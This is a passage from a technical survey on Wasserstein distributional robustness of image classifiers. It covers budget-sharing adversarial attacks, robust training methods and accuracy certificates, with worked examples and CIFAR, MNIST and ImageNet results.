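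For a neural network, the search for the best altered version of an image can get stuck at a local peak. Sinha and colleagues (2018) prevent this by training with a fixed, large enough penalty weight $\lambda$ on the distance from the original image. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, explain that when the penalty uses squared Euclidean distance, the search has a single peak if $\lambda$ is more than half the fastest rate at which the loss gradient can change. Gradient ascent then finds the worst version of each training image, and the network learns from it. A fixed weight corresponds to some radius, but Bai and colleagues warn that it need not be close to the right weight for the radius a developer wants. Sinkhorn distributionally robust optimization adds an entropy term, which spreads each image's probability over many altered versions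 instead of putting it all on the worst one. Versions with a higher loss after subtracting the distance penalty get exponentially more probability, so training can draw samples instead of searching for a maximum.

### Sharing the budget by gradient

In 2023, Bai and colleagues published what they believed to be the first attack designed for this kind of ball. For a small radius and an order above 1, they use a formula for how far each image should move. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the loss at image $x$ and $\lVert g(x)\rVert_*$ its size, measured so that it gives the fastest rise in loss per unit of movement. The distance is then

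$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\lVert g(x)\rVert_*}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \Upsilon=\big(\mathbb E\,\lVert g(x)\rVert_*^{\,q}\big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

and the worst-case loss rises by about $\varepsilon\Upsilon$. At order infinity $q$ is 1, so every image moves the same distance. At order 2 each image moves in proportion to its gradient. For two images with gradients of size 3 and 1, $\Upsilon$ is √5, or 2.24, and the images move by $1.34\varepsilon$ and $0.45\varepsilon$. The average loss rises by $2.24\varepsilon$, compared with $2\varepsilon$ if both move by $\varepsilon$.

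The attack, W-PGD, repeats such steps and projects the whole data set after each one. It works badly with standard losses, because these also reward making wrong answers worse, even though an image that is already misclassified needs no more movement. Bai and colleagues start from a loss called DLR, which compares the score of the correct label with the highest score among the other labels. Their version, ReDLR, is zero for every misclassified image, so the attack does not move those images any further.

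The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of leading RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10. The first row is for AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks with a fixed budget per image.

| Attack | ℓ∞ cost, radius 8/255 | ℓ2 cost, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order infinity, AutoAttack | 57.7 | 75.8 |
| Order 2, W-PGD with cross-entropy | 61.3 | 74.6 |
| Order 2, W-PGD with DLR | 79.0 | 78.7 |
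| Order 2, W-PGD with ReDLR | 45.5 | 61.7 |

The order-2 ball contains the order-infinity ball, so a perfect attack on the order-2 ball could never leave accuracy higher than an attack on the order-infinity ball does. The actual attack leaves it higher under both costs when it uses the DLR loss, and under one of them when it uses cross-entropy. With the ReDLR loss, accuracy is 12 to 14 points lower than under AutoAttack.

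### Finding the nearest mistakes

Le and colleagues split the attack into two stages. They first collect candidate replacements for each image, then calculate how much probability to move to each candidate. The second stage is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve exactly:

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{z'}w_{i,z'}\,\ell(z')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{z'}w_{i,z'}=\mu_i,\qquad\sum_{i}\sum_{z'}w_{i,z'}\,d(z_i,z')^p\le\varepsilon^p .$$

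Here $\mu_i$ is the probability of image $i$, and $w_{i,z'}$ is the part of that probability that moves to the candidate $z'$. The original image is always one of the candidates. When the loss counts errors, the solution moves probability from the images closest to being misclassified first and continues until the budget runs out.

For example, suppose five equally likely images lie at distances of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times $\varepsilon$ from their nearest mistakes, where 0 means that the classifier already gets the image wrong. At order 1, the distances can total at most $5\varepsilon$. The first four images use $3.5\varepsilon$, and the remaining $1.5\varepsilon$ is enough to move three eighths of the last image's probability, so the error rate is 87.5%. At order 2, the squared distances can total at most $5\varepsilon^2$, which covers the first three images and fifteen sixteenths of the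 fourth, so the error rate is 79%. At order infinity, only the first three images can become errors, so the rate is 60%. At finite orders, a solution never needs more points than the number of images plus one, so at most one image's probability has to be split.

The best candidates are misclassified images as close as possible to the originals. Ordinary attacks accept any misclassified image within a fixed budget, which may be much further away than necessary. Le and colleagues instead move each image towards several likely wrong labels, in steps of $\varepsilon/4$. When the predicted label changes, they repeatedly halve the interval between the last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one, and keep the closest misclassified image they find. Applying the same halving step to the results of other attacks lowered average accuracy at orders 1 and 2 by 3 to 20 points.

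For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at order 2, the original W-PGD attack reduced accuracy to 46.7%. Accuracy fell to 31.4% when the attack's altered images were used only as candidates for the linear program, along with further candidates from a larger-budget run and the halving step. The new search reduced it to 25.2% in about four minutes, and it gave the lowest accuracy at order 2 on all 18 networks tested.

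### Accuracy at three orders

The next table compares the three orders at a fixed radius of 8/255 for the CIFAR networks and 4/255 for the ImageNet network. The ground cost is the ℓ∞ norm, and the accuracies are percentages. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network | No attack | Order infinity | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with 94 layers | 93.7 | 73.8 | 42.6 | 28.5 |
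| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 55.5 | 25.2 | 12.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet with 28 layers | 73.9 | 39.4 | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.5 | 27.7 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.9 | 25.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

All five networks come from RobustBench. The third row uses candidates from a single existing attack, minimum-margin, at all three orders, and the new search lowers that row's order-2 figure further. The other rows give the lowest accuracy that Le and colleagues report for each network under any attack. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 94.8% on unaltered images to zero at every order.

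Accuracy cannot rise from left to right, because the balls grow. The size of the drop shows how close the images are to being misclassified. In the first row, the order-1 attack leaves 71.5% of the data misclassified while moving images by 8/255 on average across the whole data set. The misclassified images have therefore moved by at most about 11/255 on average. So this network withstands changes of 8/255 on nearly three quarters of the images but fails on most of them not far beyond that distance.

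These accuracies are still upper limits. The new search takes at most 16 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, so it finds no mistakes more than $4\varepsilon$ away, even if the adversary's budget allows larger moves. This probably explains why, at order 1, the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 keeps 2.0% accuracy under the new search but falls to zero with candidates from W-PGD.

### Training on distributional attacks

In 2025, Bai and colleagues used their attack for training. They built on TRADES, which trains a network to label the original images correctly and to give similar outputs on altered versions. They replaced the standard method's equal budget for every image with the order-2 ball. The attack uses ReDLR, but the network learns with cross-entropy because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and so gives no direction for improvement.

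A distribution ball has one budget for the whole data set, but networks train on small batches. Bai and colleagues estimate $\Upsilon$ from a tenth of the training images and give each batch a radius of $\varepsilon\,\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$, where $\Upsilon_B$ is the same quantity for that batch. Batches with steeper gradients therefore get a larger radius. If the network stayed fixed, the batches together would use exactly the overall budget.

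They took five networks that were already robust to attacks with a fixed budget per image and trained them for up to 20 more rounds. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent before and after this training, with the ℓ∞ cost and a radius of 8/255. Each network is named after the researchers who originally trained it.

| Original network | No attack | Order infinity | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
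| Zhang et al. | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| Chen and Lee | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Gowal et al. | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| Cui et al. | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| Wang et al. | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

For all five networks, accuracy at order 2 rose by 1 to 10 points and accuracy on unaltered images fell. At order infinity, accuracy rose only for the two networks originally trained without extra data. The other three had been trained on large additional data sets, but the further training used only the original CIFAR-10 images.

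The order-2 gains are uncertain because the same attack, W-PGD, was used for both training and testing. Le and colleagues later tested two of the original networks, those of Cui et al. and Wang et al., with their stronger attack. Accuracy at order 2 was about 35%, compared with the 53% and 52% in the table, and these differences of 17 to 18 points are much larger than any of the gains from training. None of these papers tests the retrained networks with the stronger attack, so those networks may have learned mainly to resist W-PGD, just as the early MNIST network of Wong and colleagues overfitted to the weak attack used to train it.

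### Transport maps

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues return to training with a fixed penalty on how far the adversary moves each image, but set it low enough to leave the adversary some power. They argue that the high penalty needed to give the adversary's objective a single peak is impractical. That penalty depends on how fast the network's gradient can change. Upper bounds on how fast the output can change, a simpler quantity, already reach about a million for AlexNet, an early image network. With penalties that high, the altered images hardly move, and training is almost the same as ordinary training.

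When the penalty on movement is lower, separate gradient ascent from each image can move the data more than necessary. In an example from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, the loss has two peaks and the starting points are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Ascent sends the first point to (2.17, 1.98) and the second to (−3.96, −2.00), for a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the destinations gives exactly the same altered data but reduces the total to 28.0. They prove that if a map from original to altered data is optimal, reassigning destinations among any two or more points cannot reduce this total, a property called cyclical monotonicity.

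The paper proposes two training methods based on this result. Multi-start particle ascent lets each image in a batch take over the altered version of any other image if that gives a higher loss after subtracting the penalty for movement, and continues the ascent from there. The other method trains a second network to move all the images. This network computes a convex function whose gradient at each image gives that image's destination. The gradient of a convex function is always cyclically monotone, so swapping destinations among the images cannot reduce the total movement.

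They trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and tested them with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 per image. This is a test at order infinity, so it doesn't show how well the networks would do against an adversary who can share the budget between images. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newly collected test sets with the same classes, and the last two columns show results on CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

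| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corruptions, average | Corruptions, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 83.1 | 81.9 | 68.4 |
| Fixed budget per image | 90.1 | 50.3 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 70.1 |
| Fixed price, separate ascent | 90.1 | 48.9 | 80.3 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 69.7 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.0 | 49.6 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 79.4 | 70.1 |
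| Multi-start ascent | 91.4 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 74.5 |
| Gradient of a convex function | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 82.8 | 74.0 |

The new methods beat the other robust ones in every column. They are well below the 75.8% that leading networks average against AutoAttack at the same budget, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues left out the additional techniques those networks use. They say their methods could be combined with these techniques.

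It is less clear that avoiding wasted movement explains the gains. If two images are more than 1 apart and neither moves by more than 0.5, swapping their destinations makes both move further. Two CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 1 differ by only about 0.02 per value, so they are almost identical. Swaps can therefore save movement only if the images move much further during training than the test budget allows, or if the data set has near-duplicates. The measured waste also isn't closely related to robustness. Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao, a sampling method related to Sinkhorn training, wasted the most movement but came third against AutoAttack, with 50.4%.

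The ordinary network was 3 to 4.5 points more accurate than the best robust network on both newly collected test sets. These sets are real examples of a shift in the data, and protection against the worst shift in a ball lowered accuracy on them overall. But on the most severe corruptions, the two new methods did about 6 points better than ordinary training.

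## Certificates for a shifted data distribution

A certificate for a distribution ball proves a lower bound on the classifier's average accuracy, or an upper bound on its average loss, that holds for every distribution in the ball. A classifier with a certified accuracy of 70% at a radius of 0.1 may still mislabel any particular image, as long as its errors make up no more than 30% of the shifted data.

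### The Lipschitz bound

The simplest certificate uses the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the loss, which is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance an image moves. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\big|\,\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\mathbb E_P[\ell]\,\big|\ \le\ L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

If $L$ is 2 and the images move by 0.1 on average, the average loss changes by at most 0.2. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) contains a short proof. A transport plan pairs original images with altered ones, so the difference between the two average losses equals the average difference in loss within the pairs. Each of these differences is at most $L$ times the distance between the two images. The average loss therefore changes by at most $L$ times the plan's average distance, and the plan with the smallest average distance gives the tightest bound.

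An example from Li and colleagues shows that this bound can't be improved in general. The loss is $|1-xz|$, where $z$ is the data and $x$ is the model's parameter, a number between 0 and 1. If all the training data lie at $z=1$, ordinary training gives $x=1$ and a loss of zero. If the data then move to $z=1.5$, the loss rises to 0.5, which is exactly the distance moved times the Lipschitz constant of 1.

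Training can also lower the constant. Robust satisficing allows a set amount of extra loss on the training data so that the loss grows more slowly as the data shift. With a tolerance of 0.2, it gives $x=0.8$ in this example. Ordinary training has a loss of 0.5 whether the data move to 1.5 or to 0.5, while robust satisficing has a loss of 0.2 at 1.5 but 0.6 at 0.5.

For deep networks, the bound is usually far too loose to be useful. The standard way to estimate $L$ is to multiply the constants of the separate layers, which assumes that one small change can trigger the worst case in every layer. Twenty layers that can each double a change give a constant of about a million, roughly the figure for AlexNet in the previous section. At a radius of 0.1, the bound then allows the average loss to rise by 100,000. Accuracy has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps from right to wrong at the decision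 boundary.

### One random copy per image

Kumar and colleagues get around both problems by having the classifier label one randomly altered copy of each image. This takes only one run of the network per image, whereas the per-image smoothing of Levine and Feizi needs a vote over thousands of copies. Because the same image may get different labels each time, "accuracy" here means the average over the random alterations as well as over the images.

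Let $\mathcal S(x)$ be the distribution of the random copies of image $x$. The certificate needs to know how much these distributions overlap for two different images. It measures this by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose that

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathcal S(x_1),\mathcal S(x_2)\big)\ \le\ \psi\big(d(x_1,x_2)\big),$$

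where $d$ is the ground cost and $\psi$ is an increasing, concave function, meaning that its slope never rises. The theorem then states that accuracy changes by at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$ between the original distribution and any distribution within order-1 distance $\varepsilon$ of it. It makes no assumption about the network.

The proof starts from a transport plan that pairs images from the two distributions, with an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$. A change of label has infinite cost, so the two images in each pair share a label. For two images at distance $d$, the probability of any event involving their random copies differs by at most $\psi(d)$, and this includes the event that the copy is labelled correctly. The change in overall accuracy is therefore at most the average of $\psi(d)$ over the pairs. Because $\psi$ is concave, this average is at most $\psi$ of the average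 distance (Jensen's inequality), which gives the bound $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

If the ground cost is Euclidean distance and the random alteration is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, then

$$\psi(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is erf(0.0707), or 0.08. A noisy classifier with 75% accuracy on the original data therefore has at least 67% accuracy on every distribution in the ball. For small shifts, $\psi(\varepsilon)$ is about $0.4\,\varepsilon/\sigma$, so with this noise, accuracy has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.8, no matter how steep the network is.

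The adversary can't beat this bound by concentrating the budget on some of the images. Moving a tenth of the images by 1 and leaving the rest unchanged also gives an average shift of 0.1. Each moved image loses at most 68 points of accuracy, so the average falls by at most 6.8 points, less than the 8 points the theorem allows.

The accuracy on the original data still has to be estimated from a sample. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 random copies and a lower confidence limit that holds with 99.9% probability, which took about 25 seconds. At an accuracy of 75%, this limit is only about 0.4 points below the measured value. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the sample presumably used each image several times. If so, the confidence limit applies to the test images and not to the distribution they came from.

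### Colour, hue and brightness

The ground cost need not be a distance between pixel values. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) is the final version of a 2022 paper, and both versions randomize the input. For natural changes, the 2022 version describes a family of alterations by a few parameters. The cost of turning one image into another is the size of the smallest parameters that do it, or infinite if none do. Applying one alteration and then another must be the same as applying a single alteration with the sum of their parameters.

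A colour shift with parameters $(\theta_R, \theta_G, \theta_B)$ multiplies the red, green and blue channels by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. For example, the parameters (1, −1, 0) double the red and halve the green before rescaling, and this shift has a cost of √2. Such a shift can change nearly every pixel a lot, so the Euclidean distance between the original and shifted images may be very large.

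| Shift | Ground cost | Random alteration | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Euclidean length of the three parameters | Gaussian noise on the parameters | erf(ε/2√2σ) |
| Colour | the same | keep one channel at random | 0 |
| Hue | angle of rotation | rotate by any angle, all equally likely | 0 |
| Brightness and saturation | sum of the two parameters | each parameter uniform between 0 and a | ε/a, up to 1 |
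| Adversarial changes | Euclidean distance between images | Gaussian noise on the pixels | erf(ε/2√2σ) |

For two of the alterations, randomizing the input removes the effect of the shift entirely. A hue shift rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. If the classifier first applies a rotation chosen uniformly from the whole circle, the rotated copies of the original and shifted pictures have exactly the same distribution. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was therefore 87.9% at every radius. Keeping one random channel and rescaling it likewise removes the effect of colour shifts, and certified accuracy was 87.1% at every radius. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the earlier sections reached 93 to 95% on unaltered pictures, so ignoring much of the colour information lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 8 points.

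With Gaussian noise on the colour parameters, the certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. For one classifier, trained and tested with $\sigma=10$, an average shift of 1, which is as large as doubling one channel, lowers accuracy by at most 4 points. Noise this strong usually leaves one channel far brighter than the other two, so the effect is much like keeping one channel at random.

Changes in brightness show how much the ground cost matters. The repaired image ball excludes any change to a picture's total brightness, whatever the radius. For a ball around the data distribution, the ground cost can be the size of the brightness change. Kumar and colleagues add $2^{\theta}-1$ times the mean brightness to every pixel, treat saturation the same way, and divide by the largest resulting value. For a picture with a mean brightness of 0.4 and a maximum of 1, setting the brightness parameter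 $\theta$ to 1 raises black pixels to 0.4/1.4 = 0.29 and the mean to 0.57. With uniform noise up to $a=12$, changing every picture in the data set this way lowers accuracy by at most 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues compared these certificates with the measured accuracy of networks on randomly shifted pictures without input noise. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained on unaltered pictures. This is a strong result because the certificate covers the worst shift, while the measured accuracy reflects only random ones. For small shifts, the certified accuracy stayed fairly close to the measured accuracy of a network trained on shifted pictures.

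The certificates cover only shifts that the chosen formula can produce. A photo of a street at dusk differs from one of the same street at noon in shadows and camera noise as well as brightness, so the formula can't turn one into the other, and the distance between them is infinite. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distance functions may not suit more complex changes, and they leave weather and facial expressions to future work.

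### Adversarial shifts and poisoned data

With Euclidean distance as the ground cost, the certificate covers any attack whose changes have an average size within the radius. Kumar and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network. To keep the average change small, they attacked only the images that needed a change below some threshold, and varied the threshold. The noisy classifiers' certified accuracy was well above the undefended network's accuracy under this attack.

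The guarantee weakens quickly at larger radii. With $\sigma=0.5$, it allows accuracy to fall by 8 points at a radius of 0.1, 38 at 0.5 and 68 at 1. To certify 50% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, the noisy classifier would need 88% accuracy before the shift. Doubling the noise lowers that requirement to 70%, but a standard deviation of 1 is as large as the whole range of pixel values, which makes the images much harder to recognize.

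The same theorem limits a way of protecting photographs from use as training data. The pictures in an "unlearnable" data set are changed slightly so that a network trained on them scores well on altered pictures but badly on clean ones. If each change has Euclidean size at most $\varepsilon$, the clean and altered distributions lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. A noisy classifier's accuracy on clean pictures is therefore at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$ below its accuracy on altered ones. In tests on CIFAR-10, the two accuracies were similar even for large changes, though both were much lower than without noise. The guarantee requires the changes to each picture to be independent of the other pictures, so Kumar and colleagues had to modify the original method, which optimizes all the changes together.

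### From a sample to its source

All these certificates start from a data set. A developer can extend them to new images by making the ball so large that it probably contains the distribution that generates the images, but the required radius shrinks slowly as the data set grows, because a sample consists of separate points. The Wasserstein distance between the sample and its source is at least the average distance from a new image to the nearest one in the sample. Halving the gaps in a grid takes 4 times as many points in two dimensions and $2^d$ times as many in $d$. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, calculates the rate $n^{-1/d}$ for a billion samples with 12,288 values each, the width of the language model GPT-3. The result is 0.998, compared with 1 for a single sample. A thousand times more data would lower it only from 0.9983 to 0.9978.

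If the source then changes, the shift adds to the radius, because the distance from the sample to the new source is at most the distance from the sample to the old source plus the distance between the two sources. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives the same kind of split for conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to find a threshold that new values will rarely exceed. If the threshold is 2 and a shift can change each value by at most 0.1, a threshold of 2.1 preserves the guarantee. The distributionally robust method adds two corrections, one for the limited sample and one for the shift.

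Later work avoids the slow rate by asking for less. A developer doesn't need the sample to resemble its source in every respect, only to give nearly the right average loss for each model that training might choose. Li and colleagues use this idea to bound a model's loss after a shift, with a sampling error that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. For ordinary training, the bound on the extra loss compared with the best model for the new data is

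$$L\,W_1(P,Q)\;+\;(J_P-J_Q)\;+\;\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\,\mathcal C\;+\;2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Here $P$ is the old source, $Q$ is the new one, and $J_P$ and $J_Q$ are the lowest average losses that any available model can reach on them. $M$ is the largest possible loss, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $\mathcal C$ measures how varied the available models are. For 50,000 images, losses between 0 and 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the last term is 0.012 and the term before it is 0.107 times $\mathcal C$. This bound avoids the slow rate that came from the number of pixels, but it is useless for a network with millions of parameters, because the usual estimate of $\mathcal C$ grows with the square root of the number of parameters and so reaches the thousands.

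*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) studies a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows, which suits an adversary whose power doesn't depend on how much data the developer has. It compares the lowest worst-case loss that training can reach on the sample with the lowest it could reach on the source. For losses between 0 and 1, the chance that one exceeds the other by more than $2D_n+t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, where $D_n$ again depends on how varied the models are and shrinks as the sample grows. With 50,000 images and $t=0.01$, this bound is about 1 in 22,000.

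The sampling error in Birrell and Shen's bounds doesn't depend on the radius. For Wasserstein orders above 1, one earlier bound had an error term that grows as the radius shrinks, and the error in others did not fall to zero as the sample grew. The results also cover ground costs that let an image move freely up to some distance and penalize only the movement beyond it. For most such costs, Birrell and Shen find that the statistical bounds for robust training are only slightly looser than those for ordinary training.

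They also cover adversaries who can change how often each image appears before moving it. The set of allowed distributions can then include the distribution at the clinic from the previous section, where a disease is twice as common as in the training data. The guarantee has extra error terms for each label, which are largest for the label with the fewest examples in the sample.

### Concave certificates

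Chu's concave certificate tightens the Lipschitz bound by replacing its straight line with a curve. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest rise in loss from moving any single image in the data set by up to $t$. The Lipschitz bound uses the line $Lt$, which lies on or above $\Delta$. The certificate uses the lowest concave curve that does so. At order 1, the worst-case average loss exceeds the ordinary average by at most the height of this curve at $t=\varepsilon$. The proof is close to that of Kumar and colleagues, with the curve in place of $\psi$. For a higher order $p$, the horizontal axis is $t^p$ instead of $t$, and the bound is the curve's height at $\varepsilon^p$.

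In the earlier example where every image lies at $4\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary, the number of errors can't rise until $t$ reaches $4\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ jumps from 0 to 1. The lowest concave curve rises in a straight line to that point, so its height at $\varepsilon$ is 1/4, or 25%. This is exactly the worst-case error rate, even though the error count has no Lipschitz constant. At order 2, the certificate is 1/16, or 6.25%, which is also exact.

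The certificate is much weaker when some images are more fragile than others, because $\Delta$ depends on the most fragile one. The five images from the previous section are 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times $\varepsilon$ from their nearest mistakes. The second image alone makes $\Delta$ jump to 1 before $t$ reaches $\varepsilon$, so the certificate's upper bound on the error rate is 100%. Chu also proves a lower bound, which here amounts to giving every image the same budget. It is 75%, and the true worst case is 87.5%. For error rates at finite orders, a single correctly classified image within $\varepsilon$ of a mistake makes the upper bound useless. All the CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section had many such images at a radius of 8/255.

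Computing $\Delta$ exactly is usually intractable for a smooth loss and a deep network. Chu gives each layer a concave function that limits how much its output can change, and combines these functions through the network into an "adversarial score". This improves on the Lipschitz bound when a layer's response flattens out. The output of a tanh unit, for example, can never change by more than 2. If its input changes by 4, the Lipschitz bound allows an output change of 4, while the concave function allows 1.93. There is no improvement for linear layers, ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) or cross-entropy loss, because their concave functions are the same straight lines that the Lipschitz bound uses. A standard ResNet trained with cross-entropy consists mainly of these parts, so its score would be little better than the Lipschitz bound.

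The main experiment used a small tanh network with two layers of 16 units to predict travel time to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 points on the road network. At radii up to 0.001, the adversarial score was well below the Lipschitz bound throughout training. It also fluctuated less than an estimate based on the loss gradient, the kind of formula behind the W-PGD attack. That estimate is accurate only for very small radii and can fall below the true worst-case loss, so it isn't a certificate. All three measures rose as the training loss fell, which suggests the network became more sensitive to changes in its input as it fitted the data better.

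In a second experiment, Chu trained networks on 1,000 MNIST digits altered by one-step attacks and measured the gap between training and test accuracy. The gap did not grow sharply when he varied the number of layers from two to six or changed their width. It was larger for digits with 196 pixels than for digits with 3,136. These results fit his argument that a network's size need not determine how well it generalizes under attack, but they do not certify any network's accuracy.

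## When one guarantee yields the other

### From single images to a distribution

A certificate for one image sets a minimum cost for changing its label. If many images have certificates, an adversary with a limited average budget can't afford to change many of the labels. Single-image certificates therefore imply a guarantee for a whole distribution, as long as both use the same distance. Let the ground cost between two images be their pixel transport distance, or infinity if their labels differ, and let $A(r)$ be the certified accuracy at radius $r$. If the images move by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, then

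$$\text{accuracy after the shift}\ \ge\ A(r)-\frac{\varepsilon}{r}.$$

The adversary has to move an image certified at radius $r$ further than $r$ to make the classifier mislabel it. If a share $s$ of the data moves that far, the average movement is more than $s\,r$. The average can be at most $\varepsilon$, so $s$ is less than $\varepsilon/r$. Every other certified image keeps its correct label.

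The best MNIST classifier of Levine and Feizi has a certified accuracy of 50% at a radius of 0.0132. An average shift of 0.001 can change at most 0.001/0.0132, or 7.6%, of the labels, so the accuracy is still at least 42.4%. In a digit as bright in total as 100 white pixels, a shift of 0.001 is equivalent to moving a tenth of one white pixel's brightness to the next pixel.

Sampling adds two errors to this figure. Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so in the worst case about 5% of the digits have invalid certificates and the guarantee falls to about 37%. The test set is also a sample, but 10,000 digits are enough to estimate a share of 50% to within one percentage point. This second error doesn't grow with the number of pixels, because the estimate only requires counting the digits that have a certificate at that radius. The bound therefore extends to the distribution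 the digits came from without the very large samples that a ball around the data set would need.

The bound is already contained in a formula that Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, take from Blanchet and Murthy. If $d(z)$ is the distance from image $z$ to its nearest mistake, the worst-case error rate over an order-1 ball is

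$$\inf_{t>0}\Big\{\varepsilon t+\mathbb E\big[\max\{0,\,1-t\,d(z)\}\big]\Big\}.$$

Setting $t=1/r$ makes the first term $\varepsilon/r$. The second term is then at most the share of images without a certificate at radius $r$, which gives the bound above. But for this $t$, the formula counts an image whose nearest mistake is at distance $r/2$ as half an error, whereas the simpler bound counts it as a whole one.

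Nobody knows the true distances for a deep network, but a developer can use the certified radii instead. The result is still valid because the true distances are at least as large. The adversary first attacks the images that need the smallest changes, so the full list of radii could give a much better guarantee than the median alone. The MNIST classifier labels 98.0% of the digits correctly, and at least half of all digits have certified radii of 0.0132 or less. Even if every correctly labelled digit had at least that radius, the budget would be enough to change 7.6% of the labels. The guarantee from the full list must therefore lie between 42.4% and 90.4%.

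Ho-Nguyen and Wright also show that the worst-case error rate is at most $\rho$ if and only if the most fragile share $\rho$ of the data lies, on average, at least $\varepsilon/\rho$ from its nearest mistakes. For example, to keep the error rate at or below 10% at a radius of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the most fragile tenth of the images must be at least 0.01 from their nearest mistakes on average. Some of these images can be much closer to a mistake if others in that tenth are further away.

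At higher orders, the adversary gains less from concentrating the budget. The same argument at order $p$ gives $A(r)-(\varepsilon/r)^p$, which at order 2 raises the MNIST guarantee from 42.4% to 49.4%. At order infinity, no image may move further than $\varepsilon$, so the certified accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is also a guarantee for the ball around the distribution.

### From a distribution to single images

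A guarantee about average accuracy doesn't certify any particular image. Suppose a classifier labels four equally likely pictures correctly. Picture A is 0.01 from its nearest mistake, and B, C and D are each 10 away. With an average budget of 0.5, the adversary can use 0.0025 to turn A into an error and the rest to move about 5% of the total probability from the other three pictures into error. The worst-case accuracy is therefore about 70%. It would be the same if B were the fragile picture instead of A, so a user can't tell from this figure whether the label of A is safe.

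A guarantee for the whole distribution does limit how many images can be fragile. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on the original data and has a guaranteed accuracy of 90% for every shift with an average size of up to 0.1. An adversary can then cause errors on at most another 5% of the data. Moving 5% of the data by 2 gives an average shift of exactly 0.1, so if more than 5% were correctly labelled but less than 2 away from a mistake, the adversary could cause errors on slightly more than 5% and break the guarantee. At least 90% of the images must therefore be correctly labelled and safe at every radius below 2. In general, if accuracy can fall by at most $\delta$ at radius $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed accuracy is also a lower limit on the share of images that are correctly labelled and safe at every radius below $\varepsilon/\delta$.

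A guarantee for the distribution also gives one for individual images if the possible fall in accuracy is smaller than the weight of one image, which is 0.01 percentage points in a test set of 10,000. In that case, the adversary can't move the full weight of any correctly labelled image to a mistake. By a result of Ho-Nguyen and Wright, the worst-case fall at radius $\varepsilon$ is then exactly $\varepsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the distance from the most fragile of these images to its nearest mistake. For example, a worst-case fall of 0.005 points at a radius of 0.0001 would mean that every correctly labelled image is at least 2 away from a mistake.

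This exception has little practical use because it covers only the images in the sample and requires a classifier that always gives the same image the same label. Kumar and colleagues use noisy classifiers. At tiny radii, their guarantee can limit the fall in accuracy to a very small amount, but accuracy on a single image can fall partway, for example from 95% of its noisy copies to 94%. A small overall fall therefore doesn't rule out a large loss on one image.

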